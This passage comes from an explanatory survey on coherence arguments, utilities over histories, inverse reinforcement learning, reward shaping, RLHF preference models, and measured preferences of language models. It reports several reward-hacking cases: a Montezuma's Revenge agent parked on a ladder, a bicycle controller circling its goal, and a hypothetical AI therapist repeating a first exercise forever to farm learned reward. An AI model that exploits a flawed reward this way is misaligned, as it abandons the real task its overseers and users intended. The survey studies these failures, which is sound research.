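| Condition | What it means | Utility of a history |
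|---|---|---|
| The four axioms alone | The past may affect preferences in any way | A separate number for each history |
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't affect how the agent ranks futures that start from the present state | $u = r + m \cdot u(\text{rest})$ |
| Additivity | This also holds when the futures are only part of a gamble | $u = r + u(\text{rest})$ |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the start and the end matter | $u = f(\text{end}) - f(\text{start})$ |

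The round trip violates memorylessness if the states are cities. In San Francisco, the traveller would rather leave if she hasn't made the trip yet and stay if she has. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the states in such cases. When memorylessness holds but additivity doesn't, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier on the value of everything after it.

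The fifth axiom in Bowling and colleagues, which the train ride before the dentist illustrated, covers both of these conditions. It allows a discount factor that varies from step to step. The axiom is equivalent to additivity if this factor is always 1, and to memorylessness if it may be any number from 0 upwards. Bowling and colleagues also explain that, in the examples about Alice and Bob, the task with two colours violates the fifth axiom, while the task about the room that Bob never enters violates an earlier assumption, that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories.

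Some goals can't be expressed as a utility function over states, even if each state includes a record of what happened. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible, provided that its average safety score isn't negative. A fast trip earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, while a slow trip earns 0 and scores +1. The company prefers a fair coin toss between fast and slow to driving fast for certain, because only the coin toss meets the safety limit. Now suppose that the taxi has to drive slowly in half of all cases, and the company chooses only in the other half. Both options then meet the limit, and driving fast whenever possible earns more, so the company's preference reverses.

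This reversal, simplified from an example in Bowling and colleagues, violates one of the four original axioms. No utility function over histories can therefore represent the company's goal, however detailed the histories are. The safety limit applies to an average over trips that might have happened, and a history includes only what did happen.

Aversion to risk is a milder case. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is exactly 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean should choose the opposite, which requires it to remember the first reward. If the state includes that first reward, a reward function on single steps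 can make the same policy optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines risk-sensitive tasks in more detail, along with tasks that have several objectives.

### Agents that keep their own records

A designer can add a record to a model with one line of mathematics, but a real agent has to store it somewhere. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when an agent's observations leave out relevant parts of the past, maximising reward isn't enough for intelligent behaviour, and the agent also has to organise its surroundings so that it can observe what it needs to know. In one of their examples, taken from a paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries.

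Writing in a notebook earns no reward at the time, and the benefit may come much later. An agent that learns from the ordinary Bellman equation treats the effects of missing information as noise, so it may take very long to discover that notes are useful. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore propose a second principle besides reward, which they call coherence, meaning a good fit between the agent and its environment. (It has little to do with the coherence of stored values in Wentworth's work.)

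To express this fit, they use complex numbers. Many learning programs estimate a value by multiplying features of what they observe, φ, by learned weights, $w$. If both are complex numbers, each has a size and an angle θ, and their product is

$$w^{*}\phi = |w||\phi|\,\bigl[\cos(\theta_\phi - \theta_w) + i \sin(\theta_\phi - \theta_w)\bigr].$$

When the two angles agree, the imaginary part is zero and the real part, which stands for ordinary value, is largest. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret the imaginary part as the agent's remaining confusion, so an action that removes confusion, such as making a note, increases the real value without any extra reward.

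The proposal is a sketch, with no algorithm or experiments. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that note-taking may well increase reward in the end, and deny only that reward drives it. Their argument is therefore compatible with the view that a reward on augmented states describes the right behaviour, but it gives a reason to doubt that agents will easily learn this behaviour from reward alone.

A record in the world also differs from one in a designer's model because the agent may be able to change it. A comment under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gives the example of someone who cares about what a ledger of past events will contain on 1 January 2050. This person can do anything they like for 25 years and then tamper with the ledger. The comment adds that a ledger nobody could ever tamper with really would be a way to build an agent that cares about histories. The writer of the timeless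 book wants readers, so a forged register would be no use to him.

### Whether any behaviour maximises something

In the debate about what to expect of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky used a round trip to illustrate self-defeating behaviour, since the traveller pays to end up where she began. He argues that strong optimisation will remove any waste that people can easily predict, so sufficiently optimised agents will look to us as if they maximise expected utility.

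Shah objects that this places no limit on behaviour if utilities can depend on whole histories. Whatever an agent does, some utility function assigns 1 to the histories in which it does exactly that and 0 to all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence. In its account of Shah's view, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* explains that even a creature that only twitches maximises such a utility function.

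Shah's objection is mathematically correct. It refutes the inference he was targeting, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system pursues goals in the world", but it doesn't show that systems with such goals are unlikely. Shah agrees that nobody would deliberately build an AI with a bizarre utility function, but he points out that this is a fact about people and doesn't follow from any theorem about rational choice.

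Ngo largely sides with Shah, and adds that no theorem requires preferences to be about states instead of histories. He also finds that states don't rescue Yudkowsky's claim if we take them literally. The traveller comes home older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories, so she is never in quite the same state again and her choices never strictly contradict each other. We normally ignore such details, but then we rely on our own sense of what is important. Ngo would rather give up formal coherence as a way to predict behaviour and use Shah's informal notion of "goal-directedness". (He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories, but still stood by the broad thrust of the argument.)

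In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Wei Dai suggested a middle way. He would group histories if no optimisation process in our world is likely to favour one over another, and let utility depend only on the group. Suppose a robot twitches in a random sequence. No optimisation process favours that exact sequence, so its group also includes many histories with other sequences. No utility function over groups can then single out the robot's actual behaviour as best.

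Dai's groups resemble Haskell's merged histories, but Haskell merges histories that one particular agent treats alike. If that agent cares about its exact sequence of twitches, Haskell's construction keeps every sequence separate, and Shah's objection still applies. Dai's version avoids the objection because it draws on facts about optimisers in general. But someone has to establish these facts, and Shah had already said that coherence theorems do little to support an argument from them.

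### What caring about the end rules out

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* instead considers only agents that care about nothing but the state at a fixed final time. The agent sees the whole state, and each action has only one possible result. The paper proves that some policies are optimal only if the utility function rates all final states equally, and it identifies exactly which policies these are.

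The proof uses backward induction. Let $u(s)$ be the utility of a final state and $V_t(s)$ the best final utility that the agent can still reach from state $s$ at time $t$. Then

$$V_T(s) = u(s), \qquad V_t(s) = \max_{s'} V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $s'$ runs over the states one step away. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest available value.

1. Suppose that, at the same time, the agent could be in either of two states, and that it can move from each of them to A or to B. The policy chooses A from one state and B from the other.
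2. If the policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A. Their values are therefore equal.
3. The value of A is the utility of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. These two final states must therefore have the same utility.
4. Each further conflict of this kind gives another equation. If the equations link all the final states, their utilities are all equal.
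5. If they don't link all of them, the final states fall into several groups. The policy's choices never rank the groups in a circle, because a circle would have made them equal. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function that isn't the same everywhere and makes the policy optimal.

The theorem applies to the traveller if she would make the same moves from the same cities at any time. She always leaves San Francisco for San Jose, San Jose for Berkeley, and Berkeley for San Francisco, although she could stay or go to the third city instead. Her choices imply that all three are equally good places to end up. If the final state also includes her money, and she prefers more, then no end-state utility makes the trip optimal. Yudkowsky is therefore right to criticise a traveller who cares only about the end state, but not one who likes round trips.

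The proof works only if different histories can lead to the same state. In an example from the comments, a building has a front door and a side door, and each gives access to Prize Room A and Prize Room B. If the final state records only the room, an agent that goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door must consider the rooms equally good. If the state also records the door, the agent can rate "Room A by the front door" and "Room B by the side door" above the other two outcomes, perhaps because it likes to walk straight on. When every state contains its complete history, no two paths lead to the same state, so the theorem rules out nothing.

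The size of the record therefore matters here too. "Read every year so far" adds only one bit to the state, so many histories still lead to the same augmented state, and the theorem still constrains an agent with this goal. But for a traveller who has to return the way she came, each outward route leads to a different state, so hardly any behaviour on the way out could count as inconsistent. Shah's objection applies fully only if the record can be as long as the history.

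Wentworth and Lorell also note that the proof fails when the agent can't see the whole state, which is normal outside games. It also fails if rewards can come at every step, since a large enough reward for whatever the agent does at each moment makes any policy optimal. They expect the result to survive small departures from perfect optimality. They compare goals to electric charges. An electric field can have almost any shape where there are charges, but strict laws constrain it in the empty space between them. Similarly, coherence limits what an agent does at times far from the ones it cares about.

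The theorem assumes that the agent cares mainly about the distant future. Whether advanced AI systems will do so is a separate question. One participant in the comments would rather discuss whether people are likely to build systems that act on preferences about the distant future. A critic replies that such a system may also have preferences about histories.

### Simple utilities or simple policies

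In an exchange with Ngo, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski accepted that utilities over all of time can fit any behaviour. He proposed adding an assumption of simplicity, so that the claim would be that highly capable agents tend to behave in ways that a simple utility function can explain, and not just a simple policy. He expected "simple goals and simple world-models" to be better than simple policies at predicting what people do in unusual situations when they have time to think. But he wasn't sure what argument would support the claim for capable agents in general, and said that the usual coherence arguments don't.

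How much this assumption adds depends on how we measure simplicity. Shah's all-purpose utility function assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one that the policy π would choose. A program for this function needs only a program for π and a fixed piece of code that compares actions, so

$$K(u) \le K(\pi) + c .$$

Every policy with a short description therefore has a utility over histories with a short description. Conversely, if the world is simple to describe, a planning program turns a short utility function into a short description of an optimal policy, as it did for state values. In such a world, the two assumptions differ little if we compare only description length. They differ greatly if a simple policy means a short list of direct rules about what to do in each situation. Cases like chess support Demski, because "win the game" predicts strong moves in positions nobody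 has seen before, and no short list of direct rules is known to do so.

Ngo replied that the real rival of utility theory is the everyday way of explaining people by their goals and beliefs. He said that under utility theory, moral rules are very complicated goals, yet many people follow them. Demski answered that a moral rule labels actions as right or wrong, so it is a policy. He would first try to describe an agent by a simple policy, and use simple utilities and beliefs where that failed. He also valued utility theory for its precision. Ngo thought that precision could mislead, and compared utility theory to behaviourism, which was more formal than intuitive psychology but less correct.

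A rule such as "never tell a lie" looks complicated only when it is written as a utility over end states. The comments on Wentworth and Lorell's theorem include a similar rule, "never use my pinky finger". Written as a preference about the world on 1 January 2050, it would need an extremely long formula to work out from the positions and speeds of air molecules on that day whether the finger had moved in the meantime. The rule about lying is short as a utility over histories, since it only has to count lies. It is equally short as a reward on single steps, which gives −1 for each lie and needs no record of past lies. If the agent can always stay silent, the optimal state value V* is even simpler, because it is 0 everywhere.

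But this reward doesn't quite capture what a strict rule-follower does. Suppose that lying once today is the only way to avoid telling five lies tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 1 for lying today and 4.5 for the five lies tomorrow, so an agent with this reward lies today. A strict rule-follower refuses. We can reproduce the refusal with a discount factor of 0, but then the values of later states don't affect what the agent does, so it no longer plans. Demski's description as a policy therefore seems better for strict rules of conduct, including any that designers might use to control an agent.

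## Inferring a goal from behaviour: when means are mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them because she believes they are healthy. An AI assistant that plans her meals should serve more vegetables in the first case, but look for a healthier ice cream in the second. More generally, choices show which states someone would rather be in now, and this preference depends on both what they want and what they believe about the world.

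An observer who has a full table of state values and knows the rules of the world can infer a reward from them. Someone watching Alice has much less information, because they see only a few of her choices and don't know what she believes about vegetables.

### Why look for the reward at all

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In one of the founding papers, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) argued for learning the reward instead of copying the behaviour because the reward is the most succinct description of a task and the one that transfers best to new situations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds that a learned reward is useful when a machine has to do better than the people it learns from, or when people need to understand what it is doing.

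In the delivery robot example, the robot's old route and state values went out of date when the bridge was repaired, but the reward rule "1 on entering Customer" still applied.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and a reward of 0 everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer can remove much of this ambiguity by watching it in many different worlds. But some ambiguity will remain however much the observer watches, and its form can be described exactly.

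### Potential-based shaping

Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for states where the trip ends. Then change the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ like this:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced this method, potential-based shaping, in 1999. To see why it leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, add up the extra terms along a history:

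$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\bigr] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. (If the history never ends, the term left over at the far end shrinks to zero when γ is below 1.) The returns of all histories that start in $s_0$ therefore fall by the same amount, and the same history is still best.

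Designers use shaping to speed up learning, since a program learns faster if it gets some reward for progress. The most extreme choice of potential is the state value itself, Φ = V*. For the delivery robot with the old bridge and γ = 0.9, this gives:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to Lane | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
| Depot to Bridge | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.09 |
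| Lane to Yard | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Yard to Customer | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Bridge to Customer | 1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Bridge to River | 0 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

The two results of driving across the bridge average to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. So the best action in every state now has an expected reward of 0, and the robot's only possible mistake, driving to the bridge, has an expected reward of −0.09. All state values are 0. The robot no longer needs to plan, because it can pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

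Someone still had to plan beforehand to find V*, and the reward now contains the results. An observer who recovered this reward would struggle to guess that the robot delivers parcels, since driving from Yard to Customer earns nothing.

The expected shaped reward of an action is its advantage, the difference between its action value and the state value:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

Advantages transfer badly when the environment changes. Suppose the repaired bridge holds 95 per cent of the time. With the six shaped rewards in the table, which depend on where each move ends, crossing the bridge is now worth 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.15. Driving from Depot to Bridge and across is worth −0.09 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.045, so the robot correctly switches to the bridge. But if the observer wrote down only the old advantages, driving to the bridge still has a reward of −0.09 and crossing it still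 has a reward of 0, so a robot with those rewards stays with the lane.

### A reward that contains a little value

Reward shaping adds the change in value between states to the reward, so an agent that returns to an earlier state loses the extra reward it gained since leaving. If a learned reward instead contains the value of the state itself, the agent can collect that value repeatedly.

Marklund and colleagues study this in a world with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A success takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there indefinitely or move to the terminal goal, where it gets a large reward $M$ before returning to the common state. The process never ends, and the agent's objective is to maximize its average reward per step.

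With ε = 0.01 and $M$ = 1,000, if the agent always tries to move on, a round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns a reward of 999. The average reward is about 9.8 per step, or ε($M$ − 1)/(1 + 2ε) in general. If the agent stays at the instrumental goal for ever, it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Without discounting or a last step, the value of a state measures how much more the agent will collect from there than its long-run average. Only differences between states matter, so the common state can have value 0. Now suppose the learned reward is 98 per cent true reward and 2 per cent value:

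| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979.4 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.8 |

The learned reward leads to the wrong behaviour even though it ranks the terminal goal far above everything else and no entry is off by more than 20. Under this reward, an agent that keeps cycling earns about 10 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal earns 18.6. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward falls from 9.8 to −1.

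With these numbers, a share of just over 1.1 per cent is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any share of value, however small, the same thing happens if $M$ is large enough and ε small enough. They name two properties of the world that make it so sensitive:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

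The first property matters a great deal. If the agent leaves the common state on half of its attempts instead of one in a hundred, a round takes four steps, and the agent gets stuck only when value makes up about 57 per cent of the learned reward.

Something like this has happened in practice. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, and finishing the level ends the game. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a reward learned from people, and it stopped at the top rung of the ladder and remained there. In an older case, a program that steered a bicycle got a reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it. (A reward of the shaping form would have charged it for moving away again.)

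Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists first ask patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward values that first short success, and cured patients stop coming, the program gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise for ever. Their theorem covers only the world with three states, and they say real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

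### How people judge short clips

Learned rewards often come from comparisons. People watch two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer, and a program looks for the reward function that makes their answers most probable. The usual model gives each clip a score and sets

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_1 - \text{score}_2)}}.$$

In most work, the score is the sum of the rewards within the clip, called the partial return. If people also think about what will happen after the clip, the program will misinterpret their preferences. Suppose each clip shows a single move from the same state, and people prefer the clip that ends in the more promising state. The program has to fit these preferences using reward alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data linking all the states, it learns the value function plus a constant. The learned reward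 is then all value, and with ε = 0.01 the agent gets stuck when $M$ is above about 1.01.

Whether people judge clips this way is an empirical question. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare a clip's partial return with its regret, which measures how bad its decisions were. The regret of one move is its advantage with the sign reversed, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its moves. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car driving at high speed towards a brick wall, but ends before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape is penalised and the crash hasn't happened yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

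Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs 1, or 2 on brick. Some squares have a coin (+1) or a roadblock (−1). Reaching the destination earns 50 and ends the game, and hitting a sheep costs 50 and also ends it. Participants recruited online learned these rules as amounts of money, played the game, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

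| Model | Average prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, although neither model is very good. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave a probability of about 57 per cent to the answer the person chose, compared with 54 per cent for partial return. A more direct test also supports regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the state value had improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

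Both models led to nearly optimal play when the program learned from large parts of the data. With smaller parts, the regret model led to it more often. If anything, the comparison favoured the partial return model, because the researchers collected a second batch of clips only to improve that model's results. Without that batch, the program that assumed partial return did worse than random driving.

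But the experiment doesn't quite show that people judge decisions. The moves in this game always have the same result, and in that case the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \bigl[\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\bigr].$$

A person who judges the clip only by its results and how promising its last state is will then give the same answers as one who looks for bad decisions. Their answers will differ only when luck is involved, for example if someone buys a lottery ticket and wins.

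It matters whether people rank clips of behaviour by partial return or by regret. Suppose a safe action always gives 0, while a risky one gives a win half the time and a loss of 10 the other half. The risky action is right if the win is 11 and wrong if it is 9. Someone who ranks the clips by partial return, without errors, puts the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so their ranking never shows which action is right. Someone who ranks them by regret prefers both risky clips if the win is 11 and the safe clip if it is 9.

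How people answer also depends on how researchers ask. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to make people's answers fit a chosen model without changing what they wanted. Showing participants the regret or partial return of each clip made them follow the chosen model closely, and so did training them to use it. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. When participants had to apply their training to a new game, those trained on one of the models no longer followed it at all, perhaps because they were tired. So two observers may collect quite different preferences from people with the same goal.

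### Using decision quality as a reward

If people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return, it learns the advantage function and treats it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, find that this is less harmful than one might expect. Shaping the original reward with Φ = V* produces the exact advantages, so using them as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

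In the world with three states, the advantage and value functions are both learned from people who think ahead. The advantage of staying at the instrumental goal is about −10.8, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards will leave at once, whereas one that treats values as rewards gets 979.4 for every step it stays.

A program never learns the advantages exactly, however, and one kind of error doesn't show up in the data. If every advantage is too high by the same amount, two clips of equal length gain equally, so the predicted preferences don't change, but the agent's behaviour may change completely. Suppose every move costs 1, so the true advantages around a circle of four moves add up to −4. If the learned advantages are all 1.5 too high, each lap earns 2, and the agent will circle for ever. If they are much too low, it may head for the nearest exit, even a bad one.

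Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids. They compared an agent that treats the learned advantages as rewards and plans ahead with one that always takes the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better by checking whether the best available loop earned more or less than zero and whether the right behaviour was to finish the trip. Adding clips that continue after a trip ends, with nothing more happening, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

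The learned advantages, used as a reward, even made learning faster than the true reward did, as one would expect from shaping. Knox and colleagues still think it is simpler to skip the planning and pick the action with the highest advantage. That seems right in a fixed world, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know the goal or use it elsewhere, because the advantages also depend on the old bridge.

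### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model also has a problem when people are wrong about the world. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip ends at the left edge of the grid, and the other is one step longer but brings the robot closer to the treasure. A person who believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right will prefer the first clip. If a program's model of the grid correctly rules this out, and the program assumes that the person shares that model, it will infer that something at the left edge is rewarding.

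They propose a different score, the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the person's own estimate of how much reward will follow:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The estimate $V$ may be wrong. The program learns $r$ and $V$ together and then throws $V$ away.

| Score | What the program assumes about the person |
|---|---|
| Partial return | They ignore what happens after the clip |
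| Minus the regret | They think ahead and are right about the world |
| Bootstrapped return | They think ahead and may be wrong about the world |

Comparing two clips that end in the same state can distinguish means from ends. A state in the middle of a clip adds only its reward to the clip's score, while the last state adds only its estimated value. If both clips end in the same state, the estimates cancel and only the rewards are left. For example, a chess player who seems to like capturing queens could watch two clips that end in the same position, one in which White captures the queen and one that begins just after an equivalent capture. A player who only wants to win should be indifferent between them, so one who still prefers the first clip enjoys the capture for its own sake.

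Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two conditions, if $r$ and $V$ fit all of a person's choices between clips, then $r$ ranks whole futures as the person does. The first condition is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over endless futures. The second is that the person judges every clip by imagining how things would continue, always with the same picture of the world, in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run.

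They also simulated two people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believes that the robot can pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The two make different choices, but the program recovered the same reward from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is 1 and the lowest square is 0. That is a lot for 25 squares, and more than eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from real people. Learning was slower when the value estimates were larger, and faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same state.

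The simulated people chose by the same formula that the program assumed, so we can't learn from the simulation whether real people do. If real people judge by regret and have false beliefs, the new model fails as well. It still works for people who judge by partial return, because the program can then learn that $V$ is 0 everywhere.

### Why simplicity isn't enough

All these methods assume some link between what people want and what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot avoid such assumptions by collecting everything a person does and looking for the simplest explanation.

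They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's cleverness, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function at all can be part of such a pair, since some planner turns it into π. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

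- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs π whatever the reward is.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what π says and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing what π says and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

The second is close to Shah's all-purpose utility function, which makes any behaviour optimal.

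One would expect a preference for simplicity to exclude such pairs, but they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any pair that fits can be used to compute π, so it can't be much shorter to describe than π itself. The pair in which the agent wants nothing needs only π and a few fixed lines of code. Writing $K$ for description length, as before, we get

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p, R) + c',$$

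where $p_\pi$ is the planner that always outputs π, and $c$ and $c'$ are small constants. There is also a mirror image of every explanation. If an agent pursues $R$ with planner $p$, its behaviour also fits an agent that has the reward −$R$ and a planner that gets everything backwards. This costs only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the correct pair for human beings is much longer than these. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their earlier selves, about which choices are rational. This part of the argument is informal, and they call its conclusion a conjecture.

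Goals are hard to infer from behaviour even when they are much simpler than people's. A simple true reward puts the correct explanation among the shortest ones, but doesn't make it the shortest. For a perfect chess player, the correct explanation pairs the goal of winning with a standard planning program, and this pair is short to describe. The player's policy can be computed from the pair, so it also has a short description. It is therefore about equally simple to say that the player wants nothing and just happens to move this way, or that it wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for that goal.

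Other measures of simplicity don't help either. Minimizing only the reward's complexity selects a reward of 0, and minimizing only the planner's complexity selects the greedy planner. Counting running time doesn't exclude the explanation that the agent wants nothing, because the planner then only has to run π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex also fails, because an observer can meet that requirement by using one of the strange explanations in some states and another in the rest.

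In practice, the result is less of a problem for the chess player than for Alice. An observer who looks for short programs may well find one that contains "win the game", but the program's simplicity isn't evidence that this part is the goal. To identify the goal, the observer has to assume that the agent plans well, which is reasonable if they know how it was built. Without any assumption, a helper that mistakes the goal can incur a very large loss. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

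Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative because they specify what counts as approximately rational and which goals are likely. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want. Looking inside the agent may also help. Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob, who has been betting confidently. Only one unlikely pair of cards can beat her hand, and she stays in the game. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair. If we could see that her decision depends on an estimate of her chances based on the cards rather than on Bob's behaviour, the first explanation would be much more likely. But we'd have to know which part of her brain represents the cards.

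### Values in how an agent divides the world

So far we have placed an agent's values in its rewards or its state values, and have taken the states as given. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that for people and other agents with limited computing power, some values lie in how the agent divides possibilities into states.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish family and is now a convinced atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?", and she might end up with a different meal if she asked "spicy or not?". Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still values part of her old life, although neither her rewards nor her explicit judgements show it.

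One could reply that Masha has kept a habit of thought, and that an agent divides the world only according to what it wants or used to want. Aronowitz accepts this for some machines. If a designer builds one robot to trim the hedges of a maze and another to find the way out, the first needs to represent the height of the hedges and the second only the floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's task from its map, but the task came first and explains the map. In people, the divisions also come from language, culture and memory. In one experiment, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when somebody changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages describe motion.

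This evidence shows that current rewards don't fully determine how people divide the world. It doesn't show that the divisions are values, and a difference between French and German verbs seems unlikely to be one. Aronowitz also knows of no study that tests whether people's past values survive in this way. Her argument about what someone like Masha should do is stronger. Masha should replace her old division if it is only an outdated description of the world, but if it is partly a value, she could also reconsider her new beliefs.

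An observer can misjudge someone's goal by dividing the options differently from the way that person does. Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option he thinks is best for them. When he buys windows, he compares single with double panes and chooses double because they are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating protects birds far better, but he doesn't think of sorting the windows that way. An observer who does will see that he bought uncoated windows and conclude that he doesn't care much about birds.

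## Language models: what their stated and learned preferences reveal

Hamza can tell an observer why he bought his windows, and language models can also answer questions about their preferences. Researchers can ask one model the same question thousands of times, or change its beliefs and ask again.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. Many then continue with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that runs tests on code. After this training, a model that prefers one situation to another may value the preferred one for its own sake or for what it leads to. It may also aim for the reward itself, or have only a collection of preferences that earned reward during training.

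The delivery robot example suggests a way to tell these apart. When the bridge was repaired, the value of Bridge rose, but the reward for entering Customer stayed the same. Similarly, we can change a language model's belief about what leads to what and see which of its preferences change. A preference that changes is at least partly derived from something else. One that stays the same may be an aim, or it may be an old stored value that the model hasn't updated.

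### From answers to a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of situations, such as getting a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and in both orders to estimate the probability of each choice.

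There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 situations, so the program asked about only some of them. It concentrated on pairs whose utilities still looked close and on situations it had rarely asked about. It then gave each situation $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and chose these numbers to fit the answers as well as possible:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 .$$

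Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the average utilities of two situations differ by 1 and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately, and those choices were also more consistent. Random choices would make a quarter of all groups of three situations circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. As with the chess networks, probes could recover much of the utility information from the models' activations.

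The utilities also predicted some answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

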